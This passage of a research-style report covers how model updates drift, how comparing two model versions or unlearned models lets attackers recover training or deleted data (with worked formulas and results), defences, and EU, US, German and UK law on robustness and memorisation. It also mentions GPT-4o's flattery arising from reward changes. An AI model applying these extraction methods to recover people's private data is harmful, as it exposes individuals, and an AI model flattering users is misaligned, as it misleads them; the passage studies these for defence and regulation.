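These experiments used networks far smaller than a modern language model, so they don't show how well replay or the penalty works at that scale. The penalty also requires storing two numbers for each weight, or 18 billion for a model the size of Qwen3.5-9B. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) cites the penalty as an example of protecting what a model has learned, but leaves open whether it suits large language models. The paper suggests putting new facts in an external store first, where people can correct or delete them, and retraining the model less often.

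### Limiting the distance from the old model

A developer can also limit how far the model's outputs move, whichever weights change. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old model π₀ and the new one π:

D(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y | x) · ln [π₀(y | x) / π(y | x)]

The sum runs over the possible replies y to a prompt x, and the developer averages the result over many prompts. If the old model refuses a harmful request 90% of the time and the new one 60%, and refusing and complying count as the only two replies, the divergence is

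0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.4) ≈ 0.23

But if only one prompt in 1,000 is harmful and nothing else changes, the average is 0.00023, about the same as moving every fifty-fifty choice to 51–49. A limit on the average can allow a large change in a rare but important behaviour, unless the developer calculates a separate average for harmful prompts.

The best evidence from large models concerns a related constraint, a penalty for mixing languages. Sullivan and Koller report that reinforcement learning made DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, mix English and Chinese in its reasoning. The penalty made the reasoning easier to read but made the model perform worse.

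### Fixed questions and fresh ones

Regression tests can detect drift before a release, but they don't prevent it. Abbas and colleagues propose testing each update on a fixed set of questions and on a fresh set that reflects new conditions. The fixed set allows a direct comparison with earlier versions, but its results can become unreliable if developers tune the model to pass it or if its questions enter the training data.

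For each pair of versions, Abbas and colleagues would measure

D = P[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

where g is the type of outcome for a request x, such as answering, declining or passing it to a person. Some disagreement is just noise. In the 2023 ChatGPT comparison, according to Kaplan, the same version disagreed with itself 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when asked again, so a developer should measure that rate first. The statistic also misses any change within a type. If the old version recommends a safe dose and the new one a dangerous dose, both have answered and D is zero, so someone still has to check whether the answers are correct. *RADE* is a proposal and reports no experiments.

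Researchers have detected changes in large commercial models, including GPT-4 in 2023, by asking the same questions at different times. Kaplan also cites a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. Outsiders who find such a change usually can't tell what caused it. A developer can check whether particular data caused it by training the model with and without that data and comparing the results.

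## What comparing two versions of a model reveals

An outsider who asks two versions of a model the same questions can measure how an update changed its behaviour. The same comparison can reveal the data used for the update. Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, tested this on models that predict the next word, like those in phone keyboards.

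An attacker may be able to compare two versions of a model when a company retrains its model on recent messages, fine-tunes a public model on its own emails, or retrains without the data of a user who has asked for deletion. The attacker needs to be able to send any text to both versions and read the probability that each assigns to every possible next token, but doesn't need the weights or any knowledge of the training data.

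### Ranking phrases by how much they gained

The attack ranks phrases by their differential score, which adds up the rise in each token's probability:

DS(t₁ … tₙ) = Σ [ M′(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) − M(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) ]

Here M is the old version, M′ is the updated one, and each term is the gain in the probability of one token, given the tokens before it. A five-token phrase can score at most 5. The table compares two phrases, using invented probabilities for their three words.

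| Phrase | Old version | Updated version | Differential score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "see you tomorrow" | 0.02, 0.60, 0.30 | 0.02, 0.61, 0.29 | 0.00 |
| "Project Heron cancelled" | 0.001, 0.0001, 0.01 | 0.001, 0.20, 0.50 | 0.69 |

In the updated version, the everyday phrase is still about 35 times as likely as the new one, so an attacker with only that version would find the everyday phrase, and thousands like it, before the new one. The old version alone doesn't help either, because it gives the new phrase a probability of one in a billion. Subtracting the old version's probabilities from the updated version's cancels what both have learned and ranks the new phrase first.

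A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ five-word phrases, too many to score. The attack therefore starts with single words, extends them with every possible next word, keeps the highest-scoring phrases and repeats. This search tends to miss phrases that begin with common words, because an update hardly changes the probability of those words.

### What the comparison recovered

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues first planted made-up five-word sentences in a collection of Reddit comments with 20 million tokens, then retrained a small network from scratch. When they planted each sentence five times, one made of rare words scored 2.83, while one that mixed common and rare words scored only 0.23. When they planted each 500 times, the scores were 3.96 and 3.92. In most of their tests, the planted sentence was the top result.

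They then added real messages from online discussion groups. When the messages were about hockey, the top results included "National Hockey League champions". Messages from a group on Middle Eastern politics contained the sentence "Turkey searched an American plane" six times. Given only the word "Turkey", the attack ranked the full sentence second. A search of the updated version alone did not return it in the top 10,000 results.

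But without that first word, the comparison missed the sentence too. A five-word sentence that appeared three times ranked first only when the attacker already had the first four words. Some high-scoring phrases, such as "Arab governments invaded Turkey", appeared nowhere in the messages. An attacker with no background knowledge therefore learns the topic of the new data more reliably than the wording of any one message.

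### The same idea on image classifiers

A language model's outputs are probabilities for the kind of text it trained on, so the attacker can read phrases from them directly. An image classifier returns only scores for its classes, and the attacker has to learn how a change in scores relates to the new images. Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Updates-Leak*, did this as follows:

1. Send the same 100 images to both versions and subtract the scores. With ten classes, this gives 1,000 numbers.
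2. Train an imitation of the target on similar data, and update it separately with 10,000 different sets of images.
3. Train another network to work out, from the 1,000 numbers, which images caused each update.

When the update consisted of a single CIFAR-10 image, the attack correctly identified the image's class 96% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. Its reconstruction of the image had less than half the error of a random image from the same class.

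Larger updates were much harder to reconstruct. After an update with 100 images, the attack identified the most common class among them only 29% of the time. For handwritten digits, its reconstructions of all 100 images were only 5.5% better than using the average picture of each class. Salem and colleagues tested only updates that used no old data, while many developers mix in old data to prevent forgetting.

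### Deletion can expose the person who asked for it

Several privacy laws let people ask a company to delete their data. Machine unlearning removes the influence of that data from a trained model. Its strictest form, exact unlearning, retrains the model from scratch without the data. But someone who kept the old version can then compare it with the new one, and the two differ mainly because of the deleted data.

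Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, showed how much this can reveal about a single person. Their attacker has the weights of both versions and some public records of a similar kind. For a linear regression,

C (β_old − β_new) = α x

where β_old and β_new are the two sets of weights, x is the deleted record and α is an unknown number. C describes how the inputs vary together, and the attacker estimates it from the public records.

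Suppose the hospital fits a linear regression that predicts how many days a patient will stay, then retrains it after one patient asks for deletion. The old weights minus the new ones are 0.003 for admissions, 0.001 for conditions and −0.003 for the constant. In the public records, the average square is 2 for admissions and 3 for conditions, and the other averages that C needs are all 1. The attacker calculates:

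- Admissions: 2 × 0.003 + 0.001 − 0.003 = 0.004
- Conditions: 0.003 + 3 × 0.001 − 0.003 = 0.003
- Constant: 0.003 + 0.001 − 0.003 = 0.001

The input for the constant is always 1, so dividing by 0.001 gives the deleted record: four admissions and three conditions.

Bertran and colleagues, using US census data from three states, recovered the deleted records almost perfectly from linear regressions that predicted income. Their reconstructions from other simple models were less exact, though many were still close. A strong membership inference attack on only one version of such models did little better than chance, so a person's data had been fairly safe until they asked for it to be deleted.

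Deep networks have no such exact formula. *Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (2024) nevertheless reports that comparing versions of these networks can reveal features and labels of the deleted data. For language models, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, gave the attacker the first half of each deleted text and the token probabilities from both versions. The attack treats the old version as a blend of the new version and the deleted text, and exaggerates the difference:

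log q = log p_new + w (log p_old − log p_new)

Here q is the attacker's estimate for the next token, and w, which is greater than 1, sets how much to exaggerate the difference between the two versions. Suppose that after a patient's name the old version gives "asthma" a probability of 0.40 and "lupus" 0.30, while the new version gives them 0.50 and 0.02. The old version alone would answer "asthma". With w = 2, q is proportional to p_old² / p_new, which is 0.32 for "asthma" and 4.5 for "lupus", so the attacker chooses "lupus".

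The table shows how often each method recovered the rest of the deleted text exactly.

| Deleted text | Model | New version only | Old version only | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News articles | Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Biology papers | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Biology papers | Llama 2 7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

Deletion worked well against anyone who had only the new version. For Llama 2 and the news articles, most of the exposure came from the old version, and comparing the two versions added about five points. The gain was much larger for Phi-1.5. It also depended on w, which worked best at 2.0 for Phi-1.5 and 1.4 for Llama 2. A real attacker would have to choose w without seeing the deleted text. In a further test on fictional patient notes written by another model, using both versions raised the recovery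 rate from 14% to 21%.

### People who never asked for deletion

Retraining can also expose the people whose data remains. In *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) prove that for certain tasks an attacker can reconstruct almost the whole dataset just by requesting deletions. The attacker needs to control only a few records, a number that can grow very slowly as the dataset grows. This holds even when the company retrains perfectly, and even for tasks that would be safe if nobody could delete anything. The proof covers specially chosen tasks, so it doesn't show that an ordinary classifier leaks this much.

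Experiments have found smaller leaks in ordinary classifiers. In *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025), querying both versions of an image classifier made it easier to tell whether a remaining record was in the training set. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports similar results for five unlearning methods and six datasets, using an attack that classifies records as deleted, remaining or never used.

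### How much fine-tuned models memorise

Companies often adapt a public model by fine-tuning it on a small private dataset. An attacker can download the original model and compare it with the fine-tuned version. *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) uses this comparison to recover question-and-answer pairs from the fine-tuning data. The attacker must know at least part of the question or the answer. The attack also works with a different public model in place of the original, but less well.

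Fine-tuning can make a model memorise text quickly. *FictionalQA* (2025) measured this with invented documents that no model could have seen before. Before fine-tuning, the models almost never reproduced the documents' endings exactly. They did so more often after repeated passes through the data, and the strongest models eventually memorised every ending. The rate stayed near zero for similar documents left out of the training, so the models can't have been getting the endings right just because the text was predictable.

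Wang and Asokan found the same problem with real emails when they repeated their Enron test on Llama 2 7B, which recovered 35.9% of the email addresses from the text that came before them. Longer training on a large added collection had a smaller effect in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), which followed a model through three stages of such training. The model's score for reproducing the collection rose only from 0.038 to 0.043 and then 0.046.

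The fine-tuning method also affects how much a model memorises. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, an addition of rank 8 has 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) found models trained this way highly resistant to extraction, even when near-copies counted as extracted text. But Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, found that Llama 2 did memorise medical text under LoRA, and memorised more at higher ranks, though the effect levelled off.

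These two results may be compatible, because Savine prompted the model with the first half of each text, while *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* used a test modelled on attacks that start from an almost empty prompt. LoRA may therefore protect a company better against attackers who have none of a record than against those who already have part of it.

Training on users' reactions may leak less data. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) cites a 2024 study that found minimal evidence that models memorise the data used for reinforcement learning. The same study found that text memorised during earlier fine-tuning often remained memorised after reinforcement learning, so later training doesn't reliably remove it.

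### What a developer can do

Mixing private data with a large amount of public data did little to hide it in these tests. When Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues added enough public text to double the dataset and retrained from scratch, the score of a planted sentence stayed at 0.23. The public text makes its own phrases more likely without making the private sentence less likely. Wu and colleagues added ten times as much unrelated text as they had deleted, and the extraction rate fell only slightly.

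Deleting several people's records at once protects them better in a simple model. If the hospital removes two patients from its regression together, the calculation above gives a blend of their records. A language model can memorise each text separately, so deleting more texts at once doesn't blend them in the same way. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the number of deleted texts made little difference.

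A more promising approach is to train on the private data first, continue on public data, and release only the final version. This cut the planted sentence's score from 0.46 to 0.01, or from 3.27 to 0.26 when the sentence was ten times as frequent. But the test used one small network, and other studies have found memorised text that survived later training.

Training both versions with private gradient descent limits what any comparison of them can reveal about one record. If the old version was trained without it, training the new one privately can't undo what the old one already leaks. In the 2019 tests, differential privacy at ε = 5 reduced the score of a sentence planted 50 times from 3.94 to 0.00045, but the model's accuracy at predicting the next word fell from about 23% to 12%. Because the sentence appeared 50 times, its formal guarantee was only ε = 250, which is too weak to limit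 leakage in practice. Newer methods lose less accuracy. But if the guarantee covers the whole update as a unit, the new version can't behave very differently from the old one, so the update can't improve the model much.

Making outputs less detailed has fewer drawbacks for the developer. Returning only the most likely next tokens made the phrases recovered by the comparison less specific to the private data, without making the remaining predictions worse. This doesn't stop an attacker who can guess how a phrase begins. In the earlier example, someone who types "Project Heron" will see "cancelled" about half the time in the new version and once in 100 tries in the old one, even if the interface shows no probabilities. Adding noise to a classifier's scores lowered the accuracy of Salem and colleagues' attack on single labels by 17%, but barely affected the reconstruction of 100 images.

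Withdrawing the old version prevents new comparisons, unless an attacker has already saved its answers. Some users may keep running the old version because they are slow to install the replacement, and a developer who has published the weights can't withdraw them. Even without the old version, according to *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026), an attacker can sometimes tell which class of data the developer deleted by trying to reconstruct each class from the new version and seeing which attempt fails.

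### Commercial systems

None of these studies compared two versions of a commercial chatbot. Most used small models and changed only the training data, whereas a commercial update may use far more data and also change the training method and the system prompt. Commercial interfaces often hide most token probabilities. The secrecy of the training data, which *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) calls a fundamental limitation, also makes it hard to check whether a recovered phrase came from that data.

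A service that releases a checkpoint every few hours gives outsiders more pairs of versions to compare, with less new training data separating each pair. But an attacker would have to save answers from each checkpoint before the next replaced it, and reinforcement learning may leave little of the users' text in the model. The evidence applies more directly to a hospital or law firm that fine-tunes a public model on its own files and then lets outsiders query or download it.

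## How European and American rules treat these weaknesses

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers leaks, adversarial examples and continued learning. It applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and the main duties fall on the provider, usually the company that sells the system under its own name. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the Act also applies to providers outside the EU if they sell in the EU.

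### What Article 15 requires

Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 15*, a provider of a high-risk system must:

- achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, keep the system's performance consistent throughout its life, and declare its accuracy in the instructions for use
- make the system "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, for example with a backup
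- protect it against outsiders who try to alter its behaviour or outputs, with measures "where appropriate" against poisoning, adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks
- if the system goes on learning after sale, eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence its future inputs

The last duty concerns feedback loops. Suppose the hospital's classifier gives each of 100 patients a 75% chance of returning, so nurses phone them after discharge. If the calls halve the risk, about 38 return instead of 75. A model retrained on those records would give similar patients a 38% chance of returning, so the hospital stops phoning them. Without the calls, 75 in every 100 return the next year. The hospital could avoid this by recording who received a call and giving the model that information. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025)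 treats these loops as one cause of data drift, alongside changes such as a new X-ray machine.

OpenAI's goblin habit involved a similar loop, because the model's own replies became training examples. GPT-4o's flattery fits the clause less well, since it probably came from changes to the reward. The broader duty to perform consistently could cover both, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and a general chatbot ordinarily is not one.

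Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have security measures appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. If it required complete resistance, nobody could lawfully sell a high-risk system built on an image classifier, because no provider can show that one resists every attack. Even the leading CIFAR-10 network gets about a quarter of images wrong under attack. The drawback of the flexible standard is that a provider can't tell from the law whether 74% accuracy under attack is enough.

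### The missing standards

Technical standards are supposed to answer that question. A company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has formally recognised, is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, among other subjects.

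Work on the standards is behind schedule. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have them ready by the last quarter of 2026. The measures included a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, covers adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks. The German standards body DIN (2026) took public comments on it until 15 July 2026. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives a publication date of 12 January 2027, just after the target.

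DIN says the draft offers "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves a given security goal. That wording suggests a method for checking a defence against a chosen goal rather than a single threshold for every system, so a provider may still have to decide how much robustness its product needs.

### Who must comply, and when

Lawmakers gave the late standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, sets the new dates. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains which systems fall under each of the two main dates.

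| System | When Article 15 applies |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for listed uses, such as biometrics, employment, education and access to essential services | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery, cars and aircraft | Not directly; the rules for those products have to take account of the Act's requirements |
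| Systems already on sale before the date that would apply to them | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems already on sale and intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A program that recommends warfarin doses would probably fall under the 2028 date, as a medical device that needs outside assessment. The Commission can also limit Article 15 for products covered by safety laws that give equal or better protection, and must specify the details by 2 August 2027. Software that reads stop signs in a car falls mainly under vehicle law. KataGo and Cursor's coding models aren't high-risk in their ordinary uses.

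The exemption for existing systems is hard to apply to models that change after sale, because a provider who retrains one must judge whether the new weights amount to a significant change in design. Article 43(4) of the Act covers the related question of when a changed system needs a new conformity assessment (the check that it meets the Act's requirements). For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment don't require a new one.

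### Change control plans for medical devices in the United States

The United States has no general federal law like Article 15, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies a more detailed version of the EU's idea in Article 43(4) to medical devices. Makers normally have to file a new submission with the FDA before significantly changing a device. In 2022, Congress allowed them to submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out the changes in it without another submission.

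The FDA's guidance of December 2024 on AI-enabled devices recommends that a plan contain the following:

- **A description of the modifications.** The maker lists each planned change, and states whether software or staff will carry it out and whether all devices will change in the same way.
- **A modification protocol.** The maker explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update, and sets the results that a new version must achieve.
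- **An impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others, and explains how it will control the risks.

For example, the maker of a warfarin-dosing program might plan to retrain it once a year on data from new patients. The maker could promise to release a new version only if its average error stays below 1 mg a day on patients kept out of training and doesn't rise for any listed age or ethnic group. If a version failed, the maker would record the failure and keep the old version in use.

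Validation under a change control plan covers only what the maker thought to test, so it could miss an unexpected change, as OpenAI's tests missed GPT-4o's flattery. The FDA reduces this risk by asking makers to limit the plan to a limited number of specific changes that they can verify. Cursor's five-hour cycle, with a fixed set of tests before each release, resembles such a plan in some ways. But Cursor also changed Composer's rewards after finding unexpected behaviour, and a device maker that made a similar change would probably need a new submission.

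The guidance allows automatic updates in principle, but there appears to be no clear public example of a cleared device that keeps learning from each patient without a separate decision to release the new version. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA noted that the AI devices it had cleared or approved typically used "locked" algorithms, which always give the same output for the same input. The agency's public list of AI devices doesn't identify any that keep learning, so we can't tell from it whether this has changed.

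### When a model counts as anonymous

The AI Act leaves EU data protection law in force, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers personal data but not anonymous information. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy authorities, concluded that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, because its weights may still contain information about individuals (Opinion 28/2024).

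To count as anonymous under the Board's test, a model must meet two conditions for every person whose data went into training:

- The likelihood that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods, is insignificant.
- The likelihood that queries will produce that person's data, whether or not the user intends it, is insignificant.

The test covers all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology.

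Because the test applies to each person, a low average rate of extraction isn't enough to pass it. The Board did not put a number on "insignificant". A model that reveals someone's phone number once in 1,000 tries would probably fail, since the number may cost little to extract from a commercial service. A model would presumably pass if nobody could realistically extract the text it memorised.

Differential privacy comes closest to proving what the Board asks for, because it limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. But the Board asks about each person, and the limit is much weaker for someone whose details appear in many records. Tests of other defences show only that particular attacks failed.

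The Board tells authorities to judge each case individually, and to expect more resistance to attack from a model that anyone can download than from one that only a company's employees can use. It doesn't demand proof against every conceivable attack. Authorities can look at how the developer selected and filtered the data, whether it used methods such as differential privacy, and how well the model resisted membership inference, inversion and extraction. A developer who can't document effective measures may be in breach of the GDPR's duty to demonstrate compliance.

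A model that fails the test isn't illegal, but the GDPR applies to the model itself, so the developer needs a legal basis for keeping and using it. The Board's test considers only people whose data went into training, though a model can affect others too. Warfarin patients outside the study were almost as exposed as those in it.

### Song lyrics in Munich

Copyright law can be stricter about memorisation. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in favour of GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters, in its case against OpenAI over nine German songs. According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the originals almost exactly in response to simple prompts, such as a request for a song's lyrics. OpenAI argued that its models reflect statistical patterns and store no specific texts, and that users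 are responsible for what they generate.

Both sides agreed that the lyrics had been in the training data, so the court didn't have to infer this from the output, as Ahmed and colleagues had to with books. PwC's *LG München* reports that the court compared the lyrics with ChatGPT's answers and concluded that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be chance. Researchers use similar reasoning to rule out predictable text, although the court had no control group of unseen songs.

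The Munich Regional Court decided that a text a model has memorised legally counts as a copy, even if it exists only as numbers in the model's weights. EU law allows some copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, explains that the court applied this exception to preparing the training data but not to training the model.

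The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics both in its models and in their outputs. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, each breach could bring a fine of up to €250,000. An output filter would address only the outputs. OpenAI could remove the lyrics from its models by retraining without them, but it would have to find every copy, including quotations. Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* describes the order as covering storage on infrastructure in Germany, so hosting the models elsewhere might also help it comply.

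Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI) on copyright* notes that the court recognised how hard it is to remove training data from a model, but still required providers to prevent further infringement. In July 2026, EU lawmakers banned AI systems that foreseeably produce intimate images of people without their consent, but they were more lenient than the court. In the recitals to the amending regulation, they accept safeguards such as refusal training and filters if these match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely.

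OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to MME (2026). It told Deutschlandfunk that the ruling misunderstands how models work, because they don't store copies that anyone can simply retrieve (*Rechtsstreit*, 2026). The weights do not contain a separate text file, but that doesn't account for near-exact output. The appeal was still undecided on 31 July 2026, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI und Urheberrechte*.

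On that day, the same chamber in Munich ruled largely for GEMA against Suno, which makes a music generator, in a case about six songs, though that ruling isn't final either. GEMA had prompted the generator with each song's original lyrics, title and style, but nothing about its melody, harmony or rhythm, according to DATEV's *Urteil GEMA gegen SUNO*. Any close match in the melody is therefore better evidence of memorisation than a match in the words.

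### Stable Diffusion in London

A week before the OpenAI ruling, the High Court in London appeared to reach the opposite conclusion in *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025). The photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI over images used to train its model, Stable Diffusion. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith found that the model doesn't "store or reproduce" the works and never has, according to Castanet's *Stability AI largely wins UK court battle against Getty Images*.

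However, the two courts heard different cases. Getty dropped its claim about training because the evidence placed the training outside the UK. It also dropped its claim about the model's outputs. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* reports that Getty says it did so because Stability AI had agreed to block the prompts in question. Getty's remaining argument was that Stable Diffusion was itself an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the UK. Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out that Getty didn't claim the model stored its pictures, so the court never had to weigh evidence such as the 2023 study that extracted individual training images from Stable Diffusion.

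The judge in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (The National Archives) gave Getty permission to appeal, calling the legal point "both novel and important". The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. No appeal judgment appears to be available yet.

The main question in the appeal is whether a model must contain a copy of a work to be an infringing copy. If so, a developer can reduce its legal risk by reducing memorisation. Otherwise, a model trained abroad on unlicensed pictures could infringe UK copyright even if it had memorised none of them, and defences against extraction would not help its developer.
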